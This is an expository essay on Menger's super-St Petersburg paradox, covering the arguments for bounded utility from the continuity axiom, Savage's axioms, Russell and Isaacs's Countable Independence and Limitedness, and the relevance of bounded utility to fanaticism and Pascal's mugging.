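# Menger's super-St Petersburg paradox and the case for bounded utility

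## Menger's result: every unbounded utility function has its own St Petersburg game

Decision theory studies how to choose between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Under its standard rule, an agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and prefers the prospect with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by probability. The St Petersburg paradox, one of the oldest problems for rules of this kind, concerns a coin game in which the player always wins a finite and usually small sum, although the average of the possible winnings, weighted by probability, is infinite. Eighteenth-century mathematicians answered that an extra sum of money is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. This idea, called diminishing marginal utility, deals with the original game.

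In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed that diminishing marginal utility does not by itself resolve the St Petersburg paradox. If a utility function has no upper limit, the prizes can be made large enough that the game's expected utility is infinite again. The economist Paul Samuelson later called such a game "Super-Petersburg". Only a bounded utility function, one that never exceeds some finite limit, is immune to this construction, and many economists and philosophers have concluded that rational utility must be bounded.

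### The coin game and its first solutions

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars: 2 dollars for a head on the first toss, 4 for a head on the second, 8 on the third. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

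The sum grows past every finite number. An agent who maximizes expected money should therefore accept any finite ticket price, although the game pays 4 dollars or less three times in four. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even 25 dollars.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a 1713 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In his version, a die is rolled until a six appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" and never worked out the sum. In a 1728 letter, the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin. His game paid 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on, half the prizes above. He offered two ways out of the paradox, both based on the idea that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it.

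Cramer first proposed a ceiling on utility, with any sum above 2^24 ducats (about 16.8 million) worth no more to the player than 2^24. The first 24 outcomes then contribute half a ducat each and all the later ones together contribute one more, so the game is worth 13 ducats. Cramer thought this not quite right, because 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried a utility equal to the square root of the money. The expected utility is then 1/(2 − √2), about 1.71, which is the utility of a sure 2.9 ducats. He considered this closer than 13 to what ordinary people would say the game is worth.

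Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently found a similar answer in a 1738 paper, and the paradox takes its name from the St Petersburg academy, whose journal published it. The English version, Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, begins with a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, so they cannot both be valuing the ticket at its average payout. Bernoulli hypothesized that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up these gains makes utility a logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. On this rule, Cramer's version of the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about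 4 to someone with 100, and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

If utility is the natural logarithm of the prize, a prize of 2^n dollars has utility n ln 2, so the game's expected utility is ln 2 times the sum of n/2^n. That sum is 2, which makes the expected utility 2 ln 2, or ln 4. A player with this utility function is therefore indifferent between the game and a sure 4 dollars.

### Menger's construction

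Logarithmic utility gives the original game a finite expected utility because the logarithm grows much more slowly than the prizes. Menger made the prizes grow faster. In his own example, in the notation of Peters (2011), a player with wealth W receives W·exp(2^n) − W when the first head comes on toss n, and so ends with W·exp(2^n). The gain in utility, measured as the logarithm of final wealth over starting wealth, is 2^n. Its probability is 1/2^n, so each outcome again contributes 1 to the expectation.

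| First head on toss | Probability | Original prize | Contribution to expected log utility | Menger's prize, in multiples of W | Contribution to expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.347 | 6.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.347 | 53.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.260 | 2,980 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 0.173 | 8.9 million | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 0.108 | 79 trillion | 1 |
| All tosses | 1 | | 1.386 (= 2 ln 2) | | infinite |

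The same argument works for any utility function u without an upper limit, not just the logarithm. For every whole number n, there is some prize x_n with u(x_n) at least 2^n, since otherwise 2^n would be an upper limit. Suppose a game pays x_n if the first head comes on toss n. The nth term of the expected utility is then at least 2^n/2^n = 1, and since there are infinitely many such terms, their sum is infinite. For Cramer's square-root function, prizes of 4^n dollars are enough. For a logarithm to base ten, an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses prizes of 10^(2^n) dollars. An unbounded function that grows even more slowly, such as the logarithm of the logarithm, needs prizes so large that they are hard to write down, but the expected utility is still infinite.

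A ceiling on utility rules out such games. If no outcome has utility above B, then no prospect has expected utility above B, because its probabilities sum to 1. Together with Menger's result, this means that a utility function allows a gamble of infinite positive expected utility exactly when it is unbounded above. A function with a ceiling but no floor still allows gambles of losses with an expected utility of minus infinity. Cramer's preferred proposal, the square root, gives infinite expected utility when the prizes are 4^n dollars, while his cruder proposal of a ceiling keeps expected utility finite whatever the prizes.

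The construction requires each outcome x_n to exist, but the outcomes need not be money. Money may not be able to deliver utilities of 2^n for large n because, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out, a government that printed a billion-billion-dollar bill to pay a winner would cause so much inflation that the bill would buy little. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested open-ended activities instead, such as entering a monastery or doing research with possibly spectacular results. Modern statements of the paradox fix the prizes directly at 2^n units of the player's own utility, without specifying what the prizes are. Every one of these prizes is finite. Anyone who denies that outcomes of such value are possible already accepts a limit on the utilities that can occur.

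The expected utility would also be infinite without the modest prizes that the player will probably win. Suppose the game pays nothing if a head appears within the first 20 tosses, and pays x_n as before if the first head comes later. The chance of 20 tails in a row is 2^−20, a little under one in a million, so the player gets nothing with probability 1 − 2^−20. But the change removes only 20 terms from the sum, and each remaining term is still at least 1, so the expected utility is still infinite. The same would be true if the game required a thousand tails. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have made the related observation that the paradox is contagious, meaning that an option with any positive probability of leading to the St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility too.

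### From a divergent sum to a preference

An infinite sum may not determine what anyone should choose. Expected utility theory ranks prospects by comparing numbers, and "infinity" here means only that the sum grows without limit, so it has no numerical value to compare. A sceptic could therefore say that the theory does not rank such games.

Hájek and Harris Nover closed this gap in 2006 with an argument from truncated games. Suppose the organiser of a game with Menger-style prizes calls it off, paying nothing, if no head has appeared by toss k. This truncated game has finitely many outcomes, so its expected utility is finite, and it is at least k if winning nothing has utility zero. The full game pays the same as the truncated one if a head appears by toss k, and pays something instead of nothing otherwise. Hájek and Nover then apply statewise dominance, the principle that if A turns out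 at least as well as B whatever happens, A is at least as good as B. So the full game is at least as good as each of its truncations.

For a sure prize of utility v and any toss number k larger than v, the game truncated at toss k has a higher expected utility than the prize and is therefore better. The full game is at least as good as the truncated game, so it is also better than the sure prize. Since v can be any finite number, the full game is better than every sure prize, including every prize it could pay out.

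A player with logarithmic utility would turn down a certain millionfold increase in wealth to play Menger's game, even if the organiser stopped it after 14 tosses. The certain increase raises utility by ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, while the shortened game raises expected utility by 14.

The argument uses expected utility for finite prospects, statewise dominance and the transitivity of "better than". It never puts the value "infinity" into a calculation. Anyone who keeps an unbounded utility function but rejects the conclusion must give up one of these three principles. Hájek and Nover conclude that "it is worth paying any finite amount" to play. That goes slightly further than comparing the game with sure prizes, because a player who pays for a ticket is poorer in every outcome. The main published attack on Menger's result concerns this difference.

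### The ticket price

In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Ole Peters, then a mathematician at Imperial College London, argued that Menger's case against unbounded utility fails because it rests on two errors.

The simpler objection concerns the smallest prize. Menger wrote that "no normal person would risk his total fortune" in his modified game. But even the worst outcome, a head on the first toss, pays W·(e² − 1), about 6.4 times the player's wealth. Anyone who stakes a whole fortune on a ticket is certain to end up several times richer, so it would be foolish to refuse. Peters is right about this, and the example is a bad one. As he also says, it is easy to repair by having the game pay exp(2^n) dollars, whatever the player's wealth.

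Peters's more serious objection is that Menger computed only the expected gain in utility from the prizes. Bernoulli had compared that gain with the loss in utility from paying the price P, which for a player with wealth W and logarithmic utility is ln W − ln(W − P). As P approaches W, this loss also grows without limit. To compare it with the unlimited expected gain, Peters stopped Menger's game after a fixed number of tosses N (returning the price if no head had come) and found that a price of W·(1 − e^−N) exactly cancels the expected gain. That price is below W for every N, so he concluded that on Bernoulli's formula the player should never pay W or more. Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula of 1814, now the standard one, takes the logarithm of the player's wealth after both the payment and the prize. On that formula too, the player should decline at a finite price, the one at which the worst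 outcome would leave the player with nothing.

The popular wording of Menger's result needs correcting. Kenneth Arrow restated the proof in 1951 and concluded that the player "would be willing to pay any finite amount of money" to play. This is false for a player with logarithmic utility, because ruin has a utility of minus infinity and no prize makes up for a real chance of it.

The correction helps the logarithm much less than Peters supposed. By Laplace's formula, a player who owns 100,000 dollars should pay all of it for a ticket to the repaired game. The player's final wealth is then exp(2^n) dollars, with an expected utility of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, but seven times in eight it is less than 3,000 dollars. The price is finite, but hardly anyone would think it sane. The second charge also depends on the logarithm falling to minus infinity at zero. Cramer's square root, which Menger's theorem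 also covers, doesn't do this, and a player who values money that way would give up everything for the version with prizes of 4^n dollars.

Jayanth Varma, a finance professor in Ahmedabad, replied to Peters within the year. In a blog post, Varma, in *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, agreed that someone with logarithmic utility would not pay a trillion dollars to play. The same person, offered the choice between a sure trillion and a free ticket, would take the ticket. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, put the distinction in terms of two quantities that Samuelson had already separated in 1977. Write X_n for the prize when the first head comes on toss n. The highest price f that the player would pay solves

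u(W) = Σ 2^−n · u(W − f + X_n),

whereas the sure sum g that would make the player as well off as a free ticket solves

u(W + g) = Σ 2^−n · u(W + X_n).

In the second equation nobody pays anything, so there is no danger of ruin. With Menger's prizes the right-hand side is infinite, and no finite g is large enough to equal it. Varma adds that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. He also notes that, according to Samuelson, Menger knew that f is smaller than g for a person with diminishing marginal utility.

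This reply settles the mathematical point in Menger's favour. The truncation argument independently supports the same point, since it also compares a free ticket with a sure prize. An unbounded utility function implies that a free ticket to the game is better than any sure sum, and the ticket price is irrelevant to that claim.

Peters also wanted to rescue the logarithm because he holds that a gamble's worth depends on how fast wealth would grow if the player faced such gambles over and over. When wealth grows by multiplication, this long-run growth rate equals the expected change in its logarithm. Varma answered that the game doesn't need coin tosses. One random number between 0 and 1 can decide it, with the position of the first 1 in its binary expansion standing in for the first head, which leaves no sequence of events to average over. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and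 Gell-Mann (2014) repeated that Menger's paper was "persuasive but invalid". They also called the idea of a one-shot gamble, outside any course of repeated choices, ill-conceived, and said their methods have little to offer on it. But the paradox is about a one-shot choice, and Peters had conceded in 2011 that his criterion assumes endless repetition, which he thought unrealistic for games like Menger's.

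### What Menger himself concluded

Menger was 21 when he wrote the paper. In a note to its English translation, *The role of uncertainty in economics*, Menger (1979) recalled that he had essentially completed it by 1923, presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927 and published it in 1934. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, a chapter of *Unexplored Dimensions* (2009), publication was delayed because Hans Mayer, the editor of the Viennese economics journal, refused the paper for containing too many mathematical formulas. It appeared only after Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, took over as editor.

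Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit if games of this type are not to produce infinite expectations, and later writers associate this conclusion with him. But he did not think a limit explained how people gamble, because they also turn down games that offer a single very large prize with a very small probability, where the expectation is finite. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger* reports his explanation that most people systematically underrate very small and very high probabilities and overrate middling ones. He added that a person's attitude to risk depends on how far their wealth exceeds what they need to maintain their present standard of living, and on what they need to survive.

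Much of this is psychology, and Menger moved freely between what people do and what they ought to do. Samuelson called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", but complained about how often it appealed to what a "normal" or "sane" man would do. The theorem is compatible with both readings, since it establishes which utility functions allow infinite expectations but leaves open whether a rational agent must avoid having such a function.

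Most economists went further and concluded that utility should be bounded. Arrow held this view because the paradox arises otherwise, and Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, wrote in 1976 that a bound was needed to avoid the paradoxes of Bernoulli and Menger. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, agrees that only bounded functions avoid the paradox, but describes the various proposed solutions as disguised attempts to supply the still-missing behavioural justification for the bound. Requiring a bound also had a practical drawback, since the logarithm and the polynomials, which are among the most convenient utility functions to work with, are unbounded. Arrow acknowledged in 1974 that Menger's result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance".

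## From Menger's game to bounded utility: intuition, axioms and dominance

Menger proved that if utility has no upper limit, some gamble has infinite expected utility. A person can accept this theorem and keep an unbounded utility function, so showing that such a function is irrational takes a further premise about what a rational agent may prefer. Writers on the paradox have looked for that premise in the intuition that no sane person would stake a fortune on such a game, in the axioms behind expected utility theory, and in the oddity of a gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

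### The appeal to sanity

Menger relied on what a normal person would do. Arrow argued for a bound because the paradox arises without one, and his argument rests on much the same intuition. Peters found a flaw in Menger's own example, but the repaired version, in which a player stakes a whole fortune and will probably lose most of it, is still persuasive.

Aumann had an argument of this kind that needs no infinite gamble. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes it, the argument compares a long and happy life with a lottery that offers a tiny probability of some wonderful prize and a much worse outcome otherwise. If utility has no upper limit, some prize is good enough to make the lottery better, however tiny the probability. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

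Jeffrey objected that nobody could offer a game like Menger's, and that anyone who does "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Buffon and Fontaine had raised similar doubts in the eighteenth century, and in 1975 Brito added that the tosses might outlast the player. If the game is impossible, nobody needs to adjust a utility function for it.

These practical obstacles are weaker than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bank needs no infinite reserve, because it can raise the money once it knows the sum. Varma replaces the tosses with a single random number, and Aumann removes the need for a bank by using non-monetary prizes. By Hájek and Smithson's contagion argument, a player who thinks the offer is almost certainly fraudulent still faces an infinite expected utility, as long as the player gives it some positive probability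 of being genuine.

A defender of unbounded utility can answer by refusing to give the offer any probability. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, argues roughly this, placing such offers outside the scope of utility theory. A commenter replied that some people do give them a positive probability and have preferences about them. The commenter's position is more convincing, because it would be strange if the rationality of a utility function depended on complete certainty about what banks, machines or gods can deliver.

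The intuition itself is less secure. The philosophers Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust it because people judge large quantities badly. In a 1992 experiment, one group stated what they would pay to save 2,000 birds and another what they would pay to save 20,000, and the amounts did not differ. Psychologists call this scope neglect. If people's judgments are insensitive to a tenfold difference in birds, their reaction to a prize of 79 trillion times their wealth, the fifth in Menger's game, is weak evidence of what the prize is worth.

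A further difficulty is that, as Menger himself remarked, people also refuse long shots with finite expectations. Their reluctance to play his game may come from how they treat small probabilities, in which case a ceiling on utility would be the wrong explanation. Even a psychological finding that every living person has a bounded utility function would not settle the matter. Russell and Isaacs agree with Nover and Hájek that decision theory must also cover the preferences of merely possible people, provided those preferences can be rational.

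### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory can derive utilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between prospects satisfy a few axioms ranks those prospects by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking that also meets two conditions on mixtures. A mixture is a prospect that leads to other prospects with given probabilities. The first condition, Independence, is that replacing part of a mixture with something better makes the whole mixture better. The second, continuity, is that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then for some probability p, getting C with probability p and A otherwise is exactly as good as B.

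Menger's game breaks continuity. Let A be winning nothing, with utility 0, let B be a sure prize of utility v, and let C be the game. Suppose you have a chance p > 0 of playing C and otherwise get A. Hájek and Nover's truncation argument applies here too. If the game is cut off after k tosses, a chance p of playing it is worth at least pk, which exceeds v once k is larger than v/p. So a chance p of the full game is better than the sure prize, however small p is.

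A one-in-a-million chance of playing is better than a prize of utility 5, even if the game is cut off just after the five-millionth toss. The same reasoning works for every positive p, while at p = 0 the player gets nothing and would rather have the prize. So no value of p makes the mixture and the prize equally good. An agent who accepts continuity for every prospect, Menger's game included, therefore cannot have a utility function without an upper limit.

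### Which axiom systems imply a bound

In their usual form, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not entail bounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia is therefore too broad in stating that their axioms, Frank Ramsey's and Leonard Savage's all do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory usually ranks only prospects with finitely many outcomes, and every such prospect has a finite expected utility, whatever the utility function. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, without limit, satisfies all of their axioms.

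The encyclopedia argues that utility must be bounded because continuity prevents any outcome or lottery from having infinite value. But finite values can increase without limit, as the whole numbers do. The inference works only if the agent also ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes and a dominance principle connects the value of those gambles to the value of their prizes. Without that principle, an agent could obey the three axioms and still rank Menger's game no higher than receiving nothing.

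Savage's 1954 system meets both conditions. The agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and Savage derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from that ranking. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound to two features. The agent must rank every act that anyone could define, and the states divide into an infinite sequence of events, none of which the agent treats as impossible. If utility were unbounded, someone could build a version of Menger's game by attaching prizes to these events, and the agent would have to rank it.

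Savage's seventh axiom then leads to a contradiction. It implies that if an act is better than every outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. Call the Menger-style act M, and let M+ be the same act with its smallest prize replaced by a larger one. M+ is better than M, because it pays more in one event with positive probability and the same in all others. But M is better than any outcome, including every outcome of M+. By the seventh axiom, M is then at least as good as M+, which contradicts M+ being better.

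Savage did not intend his axioms to force utility to be bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this afterwards (Fishburn's 1970 book contains the proof), and that Arrow found the same for a similar system. Wakker asked what was wrong with the axioms, and thought the main problem was the requirement that the agent rank all acts. He relaxed that requirement, kept Savage's other axioms, and proved a version of the theorem that allows unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already found axioms for the case where probabilities are given. They allow unbounded utility and some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as long as every gamble in the ranking has a finite expected utility.

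*Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's axioms. It adds that the theory Jeffrey developed with Ethan Bolker permits unbounded utility, since its agents rank only the prospects their world contains and cannot construct new gambles at will. The commenter compared the revision to a voting system that escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem by ignoring the elections that cause trouble. The essay's author replied that the new axioms accept every set of preferences that Savage's accept, and others too. That is a fair answer to the charge of rigging the axioms, but it does not help an agent who follows Wakker's theory, has unbounded utility and comes to think that Menger's game might be on offer, since the theory does not rank the game.

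One can also keep the game in the ranking and give up continuity. Russell and Isaacs regard the axiom as a technical convenience that is standard because it makes the mathematics easier, rather than a requirement of reason. Its defenders point out that people drive across town for a small saving, which suggests that they do not treat death as infinitely worse than losing a few dollars. But this supports continuity only for familiar outcomes, and Menger's game is not one of those. The axioms show which assumptions an agent with unbounded utility must reject, but they give little reason to think that rejecting them is a mistake.

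### A gamble better than anything it can pay

James Joyce tried to supply that reason in a 1999 book. He observed that an agent who assigns a wager infinite utility prefers it to every one of its payoffs, all of which are finite. Joyce called this absurd for bettors who value wagers only as a means to a larger fortune. Drawing on Hájek, he also argued that infinite utilities conflict with dominance reasoning. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a one per cent chance of something infinitely valuable has the same expected utility as having it for certain.

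Russell and Isaacs answer that this second argument only counts against using a single symbol, ∞, for all infinite values. A finer scale could separate the certainty from the chance. But no scale contains an outcome worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg game. Imagine an agent who values money without limit and has something worth more to her than any finite sum, perhaps true love. Trading it for a ticket would certainly leave her with less, because the ticket always pays a finite sum. True love is therefore worth more than the ticket, which is worth more than every finite sum. The same reasoning applies to any other outcome worth more than every finite sum, so no outcome is worth exactly as much as the ticket.

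Joyce's complaint about payoffs relies on prospect-outcome dominance, the general principle that if prospect A is better than every possible outcome of prospect B, then A is better than B. With an unbounded utility function, Menger's game is better than each of its own outcomes. If A and B are both Menger's game, the principle therefore implies that the game is better than itself. Savage's seventh axiom is similar but weaker, since it implies only that A is at least as good as B.

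A defender of unbounded utility could reply that the principle holds for finite gambles but fails for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs therefore describe what happens to an agent who violates it. Lin values money linearly and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach offers her 100 dollars and ticket B, for an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs 50 dollars, so if she goes and trades, she ends up with B plus 50 dollars. She prefers this to A (if she did not, the same story would work with the tickets reversed), so she goes.

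On the stranger's porch, Lin learns from her phone that B's first head came on the fourth toss, so B is worth 16 dollars and trading would bring her 116. Her own ticket, A, is unplayed and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. If she acts on her preferences at each step, she is certain to end up with A minus 50 dollars, when she could have stayed at home with A.

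If Lin foresees this, she can stay at home, but in a variant of the story foresight doesn't prevent a loss. The stranger is coming to her and will reveal the result of her ticket A before offering B in exchange for A and 100 dollars. Lin knows that she will accept once she hears a finite result. At present she considers B minus 100 dollars worse than A minus 50, so she pays 50 dollars to avoid the meeting. She could have met the stranger and kept both her ticket and the 50 dollars.

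In both stories, information makes Lin worse off by her own lights. Given some idealizing assumptions, agents who maximize expected utility in finite cases never have a reason to pay to avoid information. They would also take the advice of a friend who shared their beliefs and values and had then learned more, a test Russell and Isaacs take from Frank Arntzenius. But before her trip to Long Beach, Lin would rather commit herself to the trade than follow a friend who had seen the result of B, because that friend would always tell her to keep A.

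Russell and Isaacs trace the trouble to a principle they call Countable Independence. Ordinary Independence concerns mixtures of finitely many prospects, and the new principle extends it to infinite sequences. Let X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, … be prospects, and let the probabilities p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. If each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, then the mixture

p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + …

is at least as good as p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + …, and it is better if some Y with a positive probability is better than its X.

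Now let M be a gamble that pays x₁, x₂, … with positive probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and suppose that M is better than each of these outcomes. M is a mixture of its outcomes. It is also a mixture of copies of itself, since an agent who gets M whatever happens simply has M. Replacing every outcome with M is an improvement at each place in the mixture, so Countable Independence gives

M = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … is worse than p₁M + p₂M + … = M.

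An agent who accepts Countable Independence cannot prefer a gamble to each of its outcomes, because the axiom would then imply that the gamble is worse than itself. Such an agent therefore cannot have the preferences that Menger's game requires.

### Does infinity excuse Lin?

In a 2004 paper, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne denied that such agents are irrational. "In infinite cases," they wrote, "rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options." They noted that when infinitely many strategies are available, each may be worse than some other. For example, someone who will receive as many dollars as the number she names can always be criticized for not naming a higher one. Russell and Isaacs accept this, but it does not apply to Lin, because she could have stayed at home, and no other strategy dominates that one.

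Arntzenius and his co-authors also argued that an agent can end up badly off without reasoning badly at any stage, because her earlier self can't control what her later self will do. This does apply to Lin. Russell and Isaacs reply that the argument doesn't depend on infinity. Agents who violate ordinary Independence also end up with dominated strategies through a series of choices that each look sensible, and they could offer the same excuse. If the excuse is good, it undermines one of the main arguments for ordinary Independence, without which there is no justification in expected utility theory for weighting outcomes by their probabilities.

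The rejoinder is strong against anyone whose reason for accepting expected utility theory is that its followers avoid sure losses and never pay to remain ignorant. It is weaker against others. Lara Buchak already rejects ordinary Independence, and Russell and Isaacs do not claim to refute her. They also concede that some arguments for the finite axiom, including those about long-run averages, do not extend straightforwardly to infinite mixtures. A theorist who relied only on these arguments could consistently keep the finite axiom and drop the countable one, though she would have to accept that Lin's wasting 50 dollars is not evidence of a fault in Lin's preferences. Russell and Isaacs are unsure what to conclude, because some preferences that seem perfectly reasonable also violate Countable Independence.

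### Limitedness

Even if the argument succeeds, Russell and Isaacs show that it supports only a condition they call Limitedness, which is weaker than bounded utility. They define "twice as good" directly from preferences. A trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park, relative to staying at home, if a coin toss between the aquarium and home is at least as good as the park for certain. Under Limitedness, there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline.

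Any bounded utility function satisfies this. If home has utility 0 and the sequence starts at 1, the eleventh prospect has a utility of at least 1,024, and further doublings eventually exceed any finite bound. But an agent can satisfy Limitedness without having a bounded utility function, or any utility function with ordinary numbers as values. Russell and Isaacs's example is Maggie, for whom the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She would take a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, over a certain trip to the park. She compares prospects first by their chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break a tie.

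The aquarium's utility would have to exceed every finite multiple of the park's, so no real number is large enough. Maggie violates continuity for the same reason. Yet she has no endless doubling sequence. Starting from a one per cent chance of the park, she can double six times, to 64 per cent. After that, the next prospect must include some chance of the aquarium, and that chance can double only finitely many times before it would exceed 1. Aumann's argument from the long and happy life has the same gap. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out, it does not work against someone who gives such a life infinite value and thinks that nothing could be better.

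Russell and Isaacs's Equivalence Theorem describes which preferences their argument permits. If an agent's ranking is complete and transitive, Countable Independence holds exactly when ordinary Independence and Limitedness both hold. It also holds exactly when one can assign each outcome a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1 and rank prospects as Maggie does, by the expected value of the first entry, then the second, and so on. These are also the agents for whom every prospect is worth exactly as much as some actual or imaginable outcome, which was not true of Lin's ticket.

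The theorem allows some things to be infinitely better than others, and others to be infinitely better still, but this sequence must end somewhere. Sequences of infinitely worse things need not end, so an agent may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and do not try to defend it by intuition.

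A bounded utility function is the special case in which a list with one entry is enough. Continuity would rule out preferences like Maggie's and leave only that case. The dominance argument therefore still needs continuity, the disputed axiom, to show that utility has a numerical upper bound.

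## How bounded utility answers fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

An upper bound on utility rules out Menger's game. It is also relevant to two other problems about small chances of enormous rewards, which writers often confuse with Menger's.

Menger's game has infinitely many possible prizes, all of them finite. Fanaticism concerns a single finite prize, and is the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, however tiny, a chance of some larger finite good at that probability is better. Aumann's argument from the long and happy life was an objection to fanaticism, with the chance of the wonderful prize set at 1 in 10^100. In Pascal's wager the prize is infinite. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a chance of eternal happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice, because everything a person could give up is finite.

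An agent can accept fanaticism and still deny that anything is infinitely good. Conversely, someone whose preferences satisfy Russell and Isaacs's Limitedness can be drawn to Pascal's wager. Their character Maggie, who gives the aquarium absolute priority, reasons just as Pascal did. A numerical bound on utility blocks the wager, because even heaven has finite utility under it, and a small enough chance of heaven is worth very little.

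### One source for two problems

Within expected utility theory, fanaticism holds exactly when utility is unbounded above. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), who call fanaticism "recklessness", give a short proof in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Let getting nothing have utility 0, and consider a sure good of utility v and a probability p.

If utility has no upper limit, then for any sure good with utility v and any positive probability p, some outcome has a utility greater than v/p. A chance p of that outcome has an expected utility greater than p · v/p = v, so it is better than the sure good, as fanaticism requires.

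If no outcome has a utility above B, a chance p of any prize is worth at most pB. For a sure good with positive utility v, any probability p smaller than v/B makes pB less than v. No prize is then large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good, so fanaticism is false.

Menger's theorem shows that some gamble has infinite positive expected utility exactly when utility is unbounded above, which is also the condition for fanaticism. An expected utility maximiser is therefore a fanatic exactly when some gamble has infinite positive expected utility for her. Anyone who accepts expected utility theory and finds fanaticism absurd has a reason to bound utility, whatever she thinks of games with infinitely many prizes.

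The bound settles choices between a sure good and a long shot, but Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that in most real choices, such as voting or trying to prevent human extinction, a person slightly changes a probability that was already substantial. Suppose utility has an upper limit of 1 and will end up very close to 1 unless a one-in-a-million catastrophe leaves it at 0. Removing that risk adds about 10^−6 to expected utility. A sure benefit that would add 0.01 after the catastrophe, but only a billionth in the good outcome because utility is already near its limit, adds about 1.1 × 10^−8. The agent therefore prefers to remove the tiny risk. Tarsney proves that a theory can rule out every preference of this kind only by allowing cyclic preferences, by allowing a best possible outcome, or by sometimes not preferring the better of two sure outcomes.

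### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, introduced Pascal's mugging in a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

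The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer, arguing that for any positive probability of his keeping his word, some finite reward makes the deal worthwhile. He eventually promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

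Suppose that paying costs 10^−6 units of utility and that the agent's credence in the promise, meaning her degree of belief that the mugger will keep it, is 10^−30. If the promised reward is R units, paying is better when

10^−30 · R > 10^−6, that is, when R > 10^24.

Suppose a mugger asks an agent for money whose loss would lower her utility by 10^−6 units, and she gives his promise of a reward a probability of 10^−30. If her utility is unbounded, she pays once he promises more than 10^24 units. If her utility can rise at most 1 unit above its present level, her expected gain can't exceed 10^−30, so she keeps her money. She also refuses any promise to which she gives a probability below 10^−6, however large the reward.

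A much higher ceiling gives much less protection. The credence below which no promise can succeed is the cost of paying divided by the distance from the present to the ceiling:

| Distance from the present to the ceiling | The agent refuses every promise believed at less than |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10^−6 |
| 10^6 units | 10^−12 |
| 10^24 units | 10^−30 |
| 10^30 units | 10^−36 |
| No ceiling | No such level exists |

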